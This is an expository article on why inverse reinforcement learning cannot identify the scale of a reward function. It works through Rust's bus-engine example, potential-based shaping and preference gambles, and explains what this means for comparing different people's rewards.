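# Why reward scale cannot be identified in inverse reinforcement learning, and what this means for weighing people against each other

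## Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is trying to maximise from the agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, with higher numbers for better steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by an engineer, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in the way that collects the most reward. The reward for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Nobody knows how to write down the reward for driving well or for a particular commuter's preferred route home, so researchers try to infer it from the behaviour of people who already drive and commute.

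Without further assumptions, the recovery is never complete, because many different reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour. The simplest case is a change of scale. Someone who wants as much reward as possible will behave the same way if all their rewards are multiplied by ten. This is harmless for a program that plans on behalf of that one person, but not for one that adds up several people's rewards to choose something that affects them all, since a person whose rewards are ten times larger then counts for ten times as much.

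### A garage manager's decision

Harold Zurcher managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep a bus's engine running with ordinary maintenance or replace it at considerable expense. In 1987 the economist John Rust estimated the payoffs that best explained Zurcher's choices, and students still repeat the exercise, as in the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*. Zurcher's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of someone who acts repeatedly under uncertainty. A simplified version with invented numbers has all the parts of an MDP.

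The *states* are the conditions in which Zurcher can find an engine, here just good or worn. The *actions* are keep and replace. The *transition probabilities*, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that state s′ comes next when he takes action a in state s. Suppose a good engine has a 25% chance of being worn a month later if he keeps it, a worn engine stays worn if he keeps it, and a replacement always means a good engine next month. "Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on the engine's earlier history. The *reward* R(s, a, s′) is a number for each step, here the month's cost with a minus sign: −1 for keeping a good engine, −4 for keeping a worn one with its breakdowns, and −7 for a replacement. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to each month's reward relative to the month before. A γ of 0.8 is unrealistically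 low for monthly decisions, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

One course of events, a sequence of states and actions, is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the first month's reward, r₁ the second month's, and so on. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Keep good engines and replace worn ones" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every month. Wear is partly luck, so the same policy can lead to many different trajectories, and the natural way to judge it is by the average return. The *value* of a state under a policy is exactly this average:

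V^π(s) = the expected return from starting in s and following π.

The *action value*, or Q-function, is the expected return for someone who first takes one particular action and follows the policy only afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In plain terms it is the reward of the first step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return of all. Its values, V⋆ and Q⋆, satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

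V⋆(s) = the largest Q⋆(s, a) over all actions a.

The equation has only one solution. A policy is optimal if it picks an action with the largest Q⋆ in each state, so there may be several optimal policies when two actions tie.

For the bus engine, the best policy is to keep a good engine and replace a worn one. Its values satisfy V(good) = −1 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(good) + 0.25 V(worn)] and V(worn) = −7 + 0.8 V(good), so V(good) = −10 and V(worn) = −15. The action values follow from these state values.

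| Engine | Q⋆ of keeping | Q⋆ of replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −10 | −15 |
| Worn | −16 | −15 |

Multiplying every reward by ten makes every entry in the table ten times larger. The same action is still better in each row, so the policy doesn't change. Adding 1 to every month's reward instead raises every entry by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, which also doesn't change which action is better. Someone watching the garage would see no difference in either case.

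### From the policy back to the reward

Solving an MDP means finding the best policy for a given reward. Rust had Zurcher's choices and needed to infer the reward behind them, a kind of problem that was already more than twenty years old. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy, and found methods for some simple cases. Control engineers tend to trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman (1964), who took a fixed rule for steering a linear system and looked for every cost function under which that rule is optimal. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) credits Kalman with inventing the subject, and recounts that he found stabilising rules that are not optimal for any meaningful cost, which means the inverse problem can have no sensible answer as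 well as too many.

Economists came to the inverse problem from the study of consumer choice. Daniel McFadden's 1973 models explain a single choice by the utility of each alternative plus a random element, and Rust extended them to choices that affect later choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) recount this history in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' standard model and a leading one in machine learning imply identical choice probabilities, with the random element set to one unit in both.

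In machine learning the problem goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior", and wanted to use it to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and to teach machines skills from demonstrations. They called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. To pick one, they suggested a rule of thumb: prefer the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. The behaviour fits every reward in the set equally well, so the choice among them comes from the rule of thumb.

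Zurcher's policy is enough to copy him, but his reward is useful when something changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, support this with what economists call the Lucas critique. People's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a forecast for new circumstances has to start from what they want, and a reward that reproduces their present behaviour may not be what they want. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax has varied too little over time for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax, then computed the outcome under tax rates that Denmark had not tried. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, bring in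 more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions.

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Its engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### What "identified up to" means

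Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) made the loose notion of degeneracy precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by giving a way to describe how large the set of fitting rewards is for each kind of evidence. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward would generate if one could watch forever. The output might be an optimal policy, or the person's ranking of all possible trajectories.

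Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). No amount of data of that kind can distinguish two members of a group, so a learning method can at best find a reward in the right group. Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by the changes that turn one member into another. If T is the set of those changes, then the data determine the reward *up to* T, or, as economists say, the reward is *identified up to* T. For example, if a reward is "identified up to a positive multiplier", unlimited data would determine it except for a single positive number that multiplies the whole function.

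Whether this leftover freedom is a problem depends on what one wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues treat the use as a function as well, g, which turns a reward function into the thing wanted, such as a plan. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every member of the group then gives the same result, and it does not matter which one the learning method has picked.

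Zurcher's garage shows that the same ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and matter for another. Zurcher replaces worn engines as long as keeping one costs him more than 3 a month, so costs of 4 and 5 lead to the same policy, and an observer cannot tell which is his. Someone who wants to run the garage for him under present conditions can assume either. At a replacement cost of 12 instead of the present 7, however, his best policy is to stop replacing engines if a worn one costs him 4 a month, and to go on replacing them if it costs him 5. Forecasting his response to that price rise therefore requires knowing which cost is right. Multiplying all his costs by ten changes neither the present policy nor the forecast (the replacement cost then rises from 70 to 120, and a worn engine costs 40 or 50 a month).

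The framework also implies that anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself, so later processing cannot recover information that an earlier stage has lost. Combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than either alone when each separates some rewards that the other cannot.

All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the person's reward turns into behaviour. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or random in exactly the way the usual models assume. The ambiguity about the reward that remains under these assumptions is therefore a minimum, and real data may leave much more.

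### Why the scale matters

Temperature scales have the same kind of freedom. A Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a *positive affine transformation*. It can change the ratio of two readings (20 °C and 10 °C are 68 °F and 50 °F) but not the ratio of two differences. Warming a room from 10 to 20 °C is twice as big a change as warming it from 20 to 25 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two changes are 18 and 9 degrees. Someone can therefore compare changes on a single thermometer without knowing which scale it uses.

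Planning for one person involves only comparisons among that person's own expected returns. The *reward scale*, the positive multiplier that fixes how large one unit of the person's reward is, does not affect these comparisons. But adding one person's gain to another person's loss requires knowing how their reward scales compare. Two thermometers that have lost their unit labels present the same problem. If one reading rises by 10 and the other falls by 12, the first temperature changed more if the first thermometer is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, but the second changed more if the units are swapped.

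The Danish result shows how much wording can matter. "Most citizens would be better off" depends only on how many people gain, so it stays true however we rescale each person's reward. But "The gains would outweigh the losses" is neither true nor false until someone decides how large one Dane's unit of reward is relative to another's.

It is easy to convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit because we know that water freezes at 0°C or 32°F and boils at 100°C or 212°F. There are several proposals for measuring different people's rewards in a common unit, and they can lead to different conclusions about who should get what.

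## What a single optimal policy reveals

Suppose an observer knows the environment and the discount factor, sees what an agent does in every state, and can be sure that the agent never makes a mistake. Real observers always know less than this. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes all the reward functions that fit such a policy, for rewards that depend only on the agent's current state. With n states, such a reward function is a list of n numbers, R.

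### Ng and Russell's condition

Let P_opt be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy. Its row for state s gives the chance of each next state when the agent does in s what the observer saw it do. Let P_a be the same kind of table for some other action a. With state rewards, the values under the observed policy satisfy, for all states at once,

V = R + γP_opt V.

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_opt)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. For γ below 1 this always has exactly one solution:

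V = (I − γP_opt)⁻¹R.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_opt + γ²P_opt² + …, so each entry is the expected number of visits to one state from a given starting state, with later visits discounted.

Now let the agent deviate once, taking action a and then going back to its usual policy. Its action values are R + γP_a V, against R + γP_opt V if it doesn't deviate. The policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation helps in any state, because V then solves Bellman's equation, which has only one solution. R appears on both sides and cancels, and so does the factor γ. What remains is (P_opt − P_a)V ≥ 0, or, with V written out,

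(P_opt − P_a)(I − γP_opt)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where the inequality has to hold in every state. With n states and k actions, that makes n(k − 1) inequalities on n unknown numbers. They usually fence off a whole region of reward functions.

Some rewards lie in that region whatever the agent does. The zero reward turns the condition into 0 ≥ 0. A constant reward b also satisfies it, because every state then has the same value, b/(1 − γ). An agent with either reward is indifferent to where it goes, so it could behave in any way, including the way the observer saw. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that watching the agent in more environments doesn't help. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent would have to misjudge some agent that does care, since the two can act identically.

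If R satisfies the condition, so does cR + b for any positive c, because the constant b contributes nothing and multiplying an inequality by a positive number preserves its direction. A negative c would reverse both the inequality and the agent's preferences. Amin and Singh prove that R and cR + b lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, and that no other pairs of state rewards do. They compare choosing c to choosing between dollars and cents and call this ambiguity superficial, which is fair for a single agent.

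### Three states

Take three states, A, B and C. From each of them the agent can go to any other or stay where it is, and the observer sees that it always goes to C and stays there. Every row of P_opt is then (0, 0, 1). An agent in C collects R(C) forever, which is worth R(C)/(1 − γ). An agent in A collects R(A) once and R(C) from then on, which is worth R(A) + γR(C)/(1 − γ). The difference between the two is R(C) − R(A). The same calculation works for B, so the whole condition comes down to

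R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B).

The rewards (0, 0.1, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0, 90, 100) for A, B and C all pass this test. The third is the second multiplied by 100. But no change of the form cR + b turns the first into the second, because keeping 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 requires b = 0 and c = 1, which leaves 0.1 unchanged. An agent with the first reward finds B hardly better than A, while an agent with the second finds B nearly as good as C. The reward (0.9, 0.1, 1) also passes, so the observer can't even tell whether the agent prefers A or B.

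The policy reveals little about the rewards. If the observer began by treating the three rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, C would have the largest reward a third of the time. Knowing the complete policy therefore rules out two thirds of the possible combinations of rewards, and all the others remain possible.

Many changes to the reward preserve the optimal policy besides rescaling and potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for any function Φ of states. A common summary of the problem nevertheless says that behaviour fixes the reward up to scale and shaping. Lecture slides by Cevher at EPFL in Lausanne, for example, explain the ambiguity by the zero reward and shaping. In the three-state example, the reward in A must not depend on where the agent goes next, so Φ has to be the same in every state and shaping can only add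 a constant. Scale and shaping together therefore cannot turn (0, 0.1, 1) into (0, 0.9, 1), even though both rewards fit the policy. Something close to the common summary is true of noisy demonstrators, who sometimes take worse actions with probabilities that depend on how much worse those actions are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a result of that kind.

Amin and Singh distinguish the two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity covers constant rewards and the choice of units, and no experiment can remove it. "Experimental" ambiguity covers the rest, such as the position of B between A and C, and arises because the agent's behavior in one environment did not reveal it. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent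 passes through y whenever its shortest path to x goes through it. The observed policy is the same in both cases.

Occasionally the condition rules out every informative reward. Suppose the agent cycles forever from A to B to C and back to A. For this to be optimal, B must have the highest value of the three (or the agent would not go there from A), and so must C, and so must A. All three values are then equal, and only constant rewards fit. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, describe a similar problem with laboratory animals that pursue several subgoals in turn. A single state reward for the whole session is likely to come out as zero everywhere, which they call useless to the researchers. They therefore divide the session into segments and fit a separate reward to each.

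### The exact answer

Rewards of states alone cannot describe Zurcher's garage, where the month's cost depends on whether he keeps the engine or replaces it. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note, Ng and Russell's analysis stops at state rewards. Skalse and colleagues settled the general case, in which the reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their theorem concerns two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in the same environment. The two have the same optimal actions exactly when there is some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, such that

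the average over next states s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality if a is optimal under R₁ and strict inequality if it isn't. A change from R₁ to R₂ that meets this requirement is an *optimality-preserving transformation*. The optimal policy identifies the reward up to these transformations, and no further.

Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward, R₂. Every state has at least one optimal action, so in every state the left-hand side equals Ψ(s) for at least one action and never exceeds it. Ψ(s) is therefore the largest action value in each state, which means Ψ satisfies Bellman's equation for R₂. Only the optimal value function of R₂ solves that equation.

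Any choice of Ψ, with one number for each state, can produce a reward that fits a given policy. Each optimal action gets an average reward of Ψ(s) − γ × (the average Ψ of the next state), and every other action gets anything less than the formula yields for that action. Here are three choices of Ψ for Zurcher's policy of keeping good engines and replacing worn ones, with γ = 0.8 as before.

| Ψ(good), Ψ(worn) | Keep good | Replace good | Keep worn | Replace worn |
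|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10, −15 | −1 | below −2 | below −3 | −7 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | below 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| 0, 10 | −2 | below 0 | below 2 | 10 |

The first row contains the original costs, with −7 for replacing a good engine and −4 for keeping a worn one. The reward in the second row is a fine for doing anything other than what Zurcher does, and it contains no information about engines. The third row describes a man who gets 10 from every replacement and is pleased to find an engine worn out, because then he can replace it. He makes exactly the same decisions as in the other two rows. Nobody would believe this description of a garage manager, but that is because of what we know about garages.

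The table also shows that the optimal policy reveals less than the reward up to scale and shaping. With the original costs, replacing a good engine loses Zurcher 5 compared with the right decision, and keeping a worn one loses him 1. Rescaling the reward multiplies both losses by the same number, and shaping changes neither. An observer who knew the reward up to scale and shaping would therefore know that the first mistake is five times as bad as the second, but the optimal policy alone shows only that both are mistakes.

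*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives much the same recipe for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. It builds every fitting reward from a freely chosen value for each state at each step, minus a penalty on the actions that the agent never takes. This penalty may be zero, so the observed policy may be only one of several optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the zero reward fits again. The assumption is demanding, because people settle into habits and ignore equally good alternatives. But if it is wrong, it does little harm to planning, because the learner only marks down a good action and doesn't make any bad action optimal.

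An observer who sees only the paths the agent takes, and not what it would do in every state, learns even less. The reward in a state the agent never visits is almost unconstrained, according to Skalse and colleagues. It only has to leave the agent with no reason to go there.

Allowing only simple rewards, such as rewards of states alone, shrinks the set of rewards that fit the policy, but it can also make that set sensitive to small errors in the observer's estimates of the transition probabilities. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) show in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such errors change the full set only slightly, but that this is not guaranteed when rewards depend only on the state. Suppose an agent could take an action that leads to X or Y with equal probability, but instead chooses one that leads to X 50.1% of the time and to Y otherwise.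 If its reward depends only on the state, it must like X at least as much as Y. An observer who estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% will conclude that it likes Y at least as much as X.

### How the early algorithms picked one reward

Ng and Russell's rule of thumb for picking one of the fitting rewards works by margins. In each state, take the expected value of the next state under the observed action and subtract the same thing for the second-best action. Add up these margins over all states, and prefer the reward with the largest total. To favour simple rewards they also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the rewards, which tends to produce solutions with zeros in most states. Finally, no reward may be larger in absolute value than some cap. The full problem, as Zhu and colleagues set it out, is to

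maximise (total margin) − λ × (sum of |R(s)|),
subject to Ng and Russell's condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large.

The three-state example can be solved by hand. The margin is R(C) minus the larger of R(A) and R(B) in every state, so the total is three times that. With a small penalty (λ below 1.5), the best reward for (A, B, C) is (−R_max, −R_max, R_max). With λ between 1.5 and 3, it is (0, 0, R_max). Above 3, the penalty outweighs any possible margin, and the program returns zero everywhere. So if the agent's true reward is (0, 0.9, 1), the program never recovers it. Away from the values of λ at which solutions tie, the rule always makes A and B equal, though the agent's behaviour gives no evidence that they are.

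The cap, R_max, sets the scale of the reward. Multiplying R by ten makes the margins and the penalty both ten times larger, so the score is ten times larger too. Without a cap, any reward with a positive score could be scaled up to score higher, so there would be no best one. The cap is there, in the words of The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, "to prevent arbitrarily large differences". The penalty can't settle the size of the rewards, since it grows in step with the margins, but it affects which states get a reward, and whether any do. The size of the winning reward is exactly proportional to R_max, and Zhu and colleagues remark that users can "simply assign their favorite positive number" to it.

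Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy, with λ = 2 and a cap of 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length, so a cap of 1 would have given the same 0.85. The test measures how well the method recovers the pattern of rewards across the grid, not their scale.

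Amin and Singh used a stricter measure, the largest error on any single square. In their 10 × 10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They generated 100 random mazes and applied the margin rule to each with a range of penalties. Even in the best combination of maze and penalty, the largest error averaged more than 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The policy for one maze didn't contain the information needed to recover the rewards, and the margin rule was a poor substitute for it.

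This ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to copy the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built an algorithm to do this, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and distance from the car in front. They acknowledge that it may never recover the expert's reward, but they prove that its policy does almost as well as the expert's when judged by that unknown reward.

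Later work has moved away from choosing a single reward. Metelli and colleagues estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior and leave the choice to whoever needs just one. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes this set as containing every objective that the expert may be pursuing. Reporting the whole set is more transparent than choosing by a rule of thumb, but Metelli and colleagues still cap rewards, for simplicity, between −1 and 1. They say that this loses no generality, which is right for one expert because any reward can be rescaled to fit this range.

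The caps start to matter when there are two experts. Suppose an analyst fits one commuter's reward with a cap of 1 and another's with a cap of 100, and each reward explains its commuter's behaviour perfectly. If both commuters always take the quickest road, the second reward can be exactly 100 times the first, and that difference comes only from the caps the analyst chose.

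## Gambles, many environments and potential-based shaping

A commuter who always takes the quickest road never shows whether the scenic road is nearly as good or far worse. A researcher could find out by changing the conditions, for instance by closing the quickest road, or by offering a choice between the scenic road and a fast one that is sometimes jammed. Enough such experiments on someone who always picks the best option determine the reward, except for its scale and potential-based shaping.

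### Why shaping changes no decision

Shaping, as before, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of each step, where Φ is called the potential. Along a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Since the agent doesn't choose its starting state, the same policies remain optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the path.

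In Zurcher's garage, with γ = 0.8, let Φ be 0 for a good engine and 10 for a worn one. Shaping then adds 8 in a month when a good engine wears out, −2 when a worn engine stays worn, −10 when Zurcher replaces a worn engine, and 0 when a good engine is followed by a good one. The three courses of events below start with a worn engine. In each, to keep the sums short, a new engine never wears out and Zurcher never replaces it.

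| What Zurcher does | Original return | Added by shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it at once | −11 | −10 | −21 |
| Keeps it for a month, then replaces it | −12.8 | −2 + 0.8 × (−10) = −10 | −22.8 |
| Keeps it forever | −20 | −2/(1 − 0.8) = −10 | −30 |

The shaped reward is strange, because someone with it gains 7 in any month when a good engine wears out and loses 17 for replacing a worn one. But that person would make all the same decisions as Zurcher, and would lose the same 1.8 by delaying a replacement for a month.

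If the task ends after finitely many steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, so an agent could gain by ending in a state with a high potential. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in every state where the task can end.

Engineers also use shaping deliberately. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that programs learn slowly when rewards are rare or come late, and that an extra signal can speed them up. A potential that rises towards the goal rewards a robot for getting closer and penalizes it for moving away, so it can't gain reward by going back and forth. Bonuses without such a penalty can encourage bad decisions. If Zurcher received a bonus of 10 for every replacement, he would replace the engine every month, good or worn, and make 3 each time.

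### The converse

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that, for someone who knows nothing about the transition probabilities, potential-based shaping is the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Robusta* (2021) restates the full theorem, which is that if an addition F is not of this form, there is some environment and some reward for which no policy that is optimal after the addition was optimal before it.

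The proof runs roughly as follows. Suppose F adds a total of 3 along one trajectory and 5 along another that starts in the same state. Some environment offers the agent a choice between these two trajectories, and some reward makes the first better by 1. Adding F makes the second better by 1, so the agent switches. A safe F must therefore add the same total along every trajectory from a given state s. Call this total −Φ(s). It consists of the addition on the first step plus γ times the total from the next state onwards:

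−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is shaping.

The 1999 proof assumes that any state might follow any other. In practice, people can usually rule out some transitions. The designer of a maze robot may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump from one end of the maze to the other. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping is still the only safe addition in many such cases. Their result holds if, wherever two different states could come next, the agent might be able to choose between them.

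The theorem is about additions that are safe for every reward and every environment the designer considers possible, so it doesn't support the common summary that behaviour fixes the reward up to scale and shaping. It also doesn't cover rescaling, because multiplying a reward by ten means adding nine times the reward itself, and that addition depends on the reward.

### What choices between gambles reveal

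John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to measure a person's preferences with gambles. Their theorem applies to anyone whose choices satisfy four conditions:

- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference.
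- No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

Such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes as "unique up to positive affine transformation".

To measure a person's utilities, we can assign 0 to the worst outcome, A, and 1 to the best, C. For any outcome B in between, we then find the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for sure and a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. The utility of B is p. If we had assigned 20 to A and 70 to C, the same indifference would give B a utility of 20 + 50p. The starting point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and the person's choices determine everything else.

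In the earlier example with three states, the agent always went to C, which left open whether the rewards of A, B and C were (0, 0.1, 1) or (0, 0.9, 1). An observer can tell these apart by offering the agent a choice between staying in B forever and an even chance of ending up in A or C forever. The gamble is worth as much as a state with a reward of 0.5, so the agent takes it if B's reward is 0.1 and refuses it if B's reward is 0.9. Further gambles narrow the range. An agent with a reward of 0.9 for B also refuses a 75% or 87.5% chance of C, and otherwise A, but accepts a 93.75% chance. After these four choices, the observer knows that B's reward lies between 0.875 and 0.9375 if A's is 0 and C's is 1. An agent with rewards (0, 90, 100) makes the same four choices.

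We can also use gambles to find out whether a worn engine costs Zurcher 4 or 5 a month, which we can't determine from his policy. Suppose he has a worn engine and must either keep it forever or accept a coin toss. Keeping it has a return of −20 if it costs him 4 a month and −25 if it costs him 5. The coin toss leads to either a single replacement that lasts forever (−11) or a replacement every month (−35), so its expected return is −23. He therefore prefers to keep the worn engine if it costs him 4 a month and to take the coin toss if it costs him 5.

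Skalse and colleagues consider a person who ranks all gambles over trajectories by expected return. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this ranking determines the return G up to a change from G to cG − k, with c positive. Skalse and colleagues prove that changing the return in this way corresponds to multiplying the reward of each step by c and then shaping it with a potential that equals k in every possible starting state. The ranking also leaves the rewards for steps that can never happen undetermined, since they don't affect any return.

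The potential has to be the same in all starting states because a gamble can also decide where a trajectory begins. The potential used for the garage above breaks this rule, since it is 0 for a good engine and 10 for a worn one. Starting with a worn engine and replacing it at once has a return of −11. Starting with a good engine that wears out in the first month and is never replaced has a return of −17, so Zurcher prefers the first. Shaping lowers the first return to −21 and leaves the second at −17, so the peculiar man prefers the second. Their policies are identical, but a choice between these two trajectories would distinguish them.

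The common summary is exactly right for choices between gambles, which determine the reward up to scale and potential-based shaping, subject to the condition on starting states. But this takes a great deal of evidence, because the person has to rank gambles over entire futures, including futures they would never choose.

### An experimenter who chooses the environment

Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter can get much the same information without asking about gambles, by watching the agent act in suitably chosen environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and first assume that the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities.

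The experimenter first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. Each experiment pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The state where it settles has at least as high a reward as the other, so testing all the pairs at once halves the number of candidates for the best state. The worst state can be found in the same way. Every other state then gets its own gamble, in which the agent can stay there forever or take a lottery that leads permanently to the best or worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds after each round, as in the three-state example. With 100 states, seven rounds are enough to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and ten more to place every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the distance between the highest and lowest rewards.

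Amin and Singh concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. A psychologist can build walls in a maze but can't teleport a mouse from one corner to another. Distance can still partly take the place of probability. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to square y rather than square x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the other squares are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x. Amin and Singh suggest that an experimenter with a limited choice of mazes always pick the one that is sure to rule out the most rewards. They prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

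Observing behaviour in several environments is even more useful when the reward can depend on what happens next. Suppose keeping a good engine costs Zurcher an average of 1 a month. He might pay 1 every month, or pay 4 in the one month in four when the engine wears out and nothing in the others. His choices are the same either way because the average is the same. But if engines start wearing out half the time, the average cost rises to 2 under the second description and stays at 1 under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large. For any choice of averages for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward has those averages in the new environment and fits the old behaviour perfectly.

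The experimenter cannot determine the positive multiplier c or the constant b in cR + b, however many environments they try. Adding b is a special case of shaping in which every state has the potential −b/(1 − γ). For noisy choosers, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition on the environment under which shaping can only add a constant to a reward that depends on the state alone.

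No experiment on an optimal chooser can reveal the scale c, because the choices show only which available option has the highest expected return. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies every option's expected return by c, so the highest stays the highest. This holds for any number of options and for any probabilities, delays and stakes.

Asking people what they would pay doesn't identify the scale either. Suppose one commuter would pay at most €5 to save half an hour and another would pay €50. The second may care ten times as much about time, or a tenth as much about money. Each answer gives the value of time relative to money for one person, and rescaling that person's reward leaves this ratio unchanged.

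### People who dislike risk

So far the agent has maximised expected return, so it is indifferent between €50 and an even chance of €100 or nothing, but many people prefer one to the other. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose a model in which a person maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the return and U is some increasing function. If U is a straight line, this is the same as maximising expected return. If U is concave, meaning that it flattens as the return grows, the person is risk-averse and gives up some expected return to reduce risk. If U is convex, meaning that it gets steeper, the person seeks out risk.

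Suppose prizes A, B and C have returns of 0, 0.3 and 1, and U is the square root. B then has a utility of √0.3, or about 0.55, and an even chance of A or C has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person takes B. An observer who assumes that people maximise expected return would conclude that B's return is more than half of C's, and further gambles would lead the observer to a figure of 0.55 rather than 0.3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still holds, but the gambles measure U(G), so they don't show how much of the 0.55 comes from liking B and how much from disliking risk.

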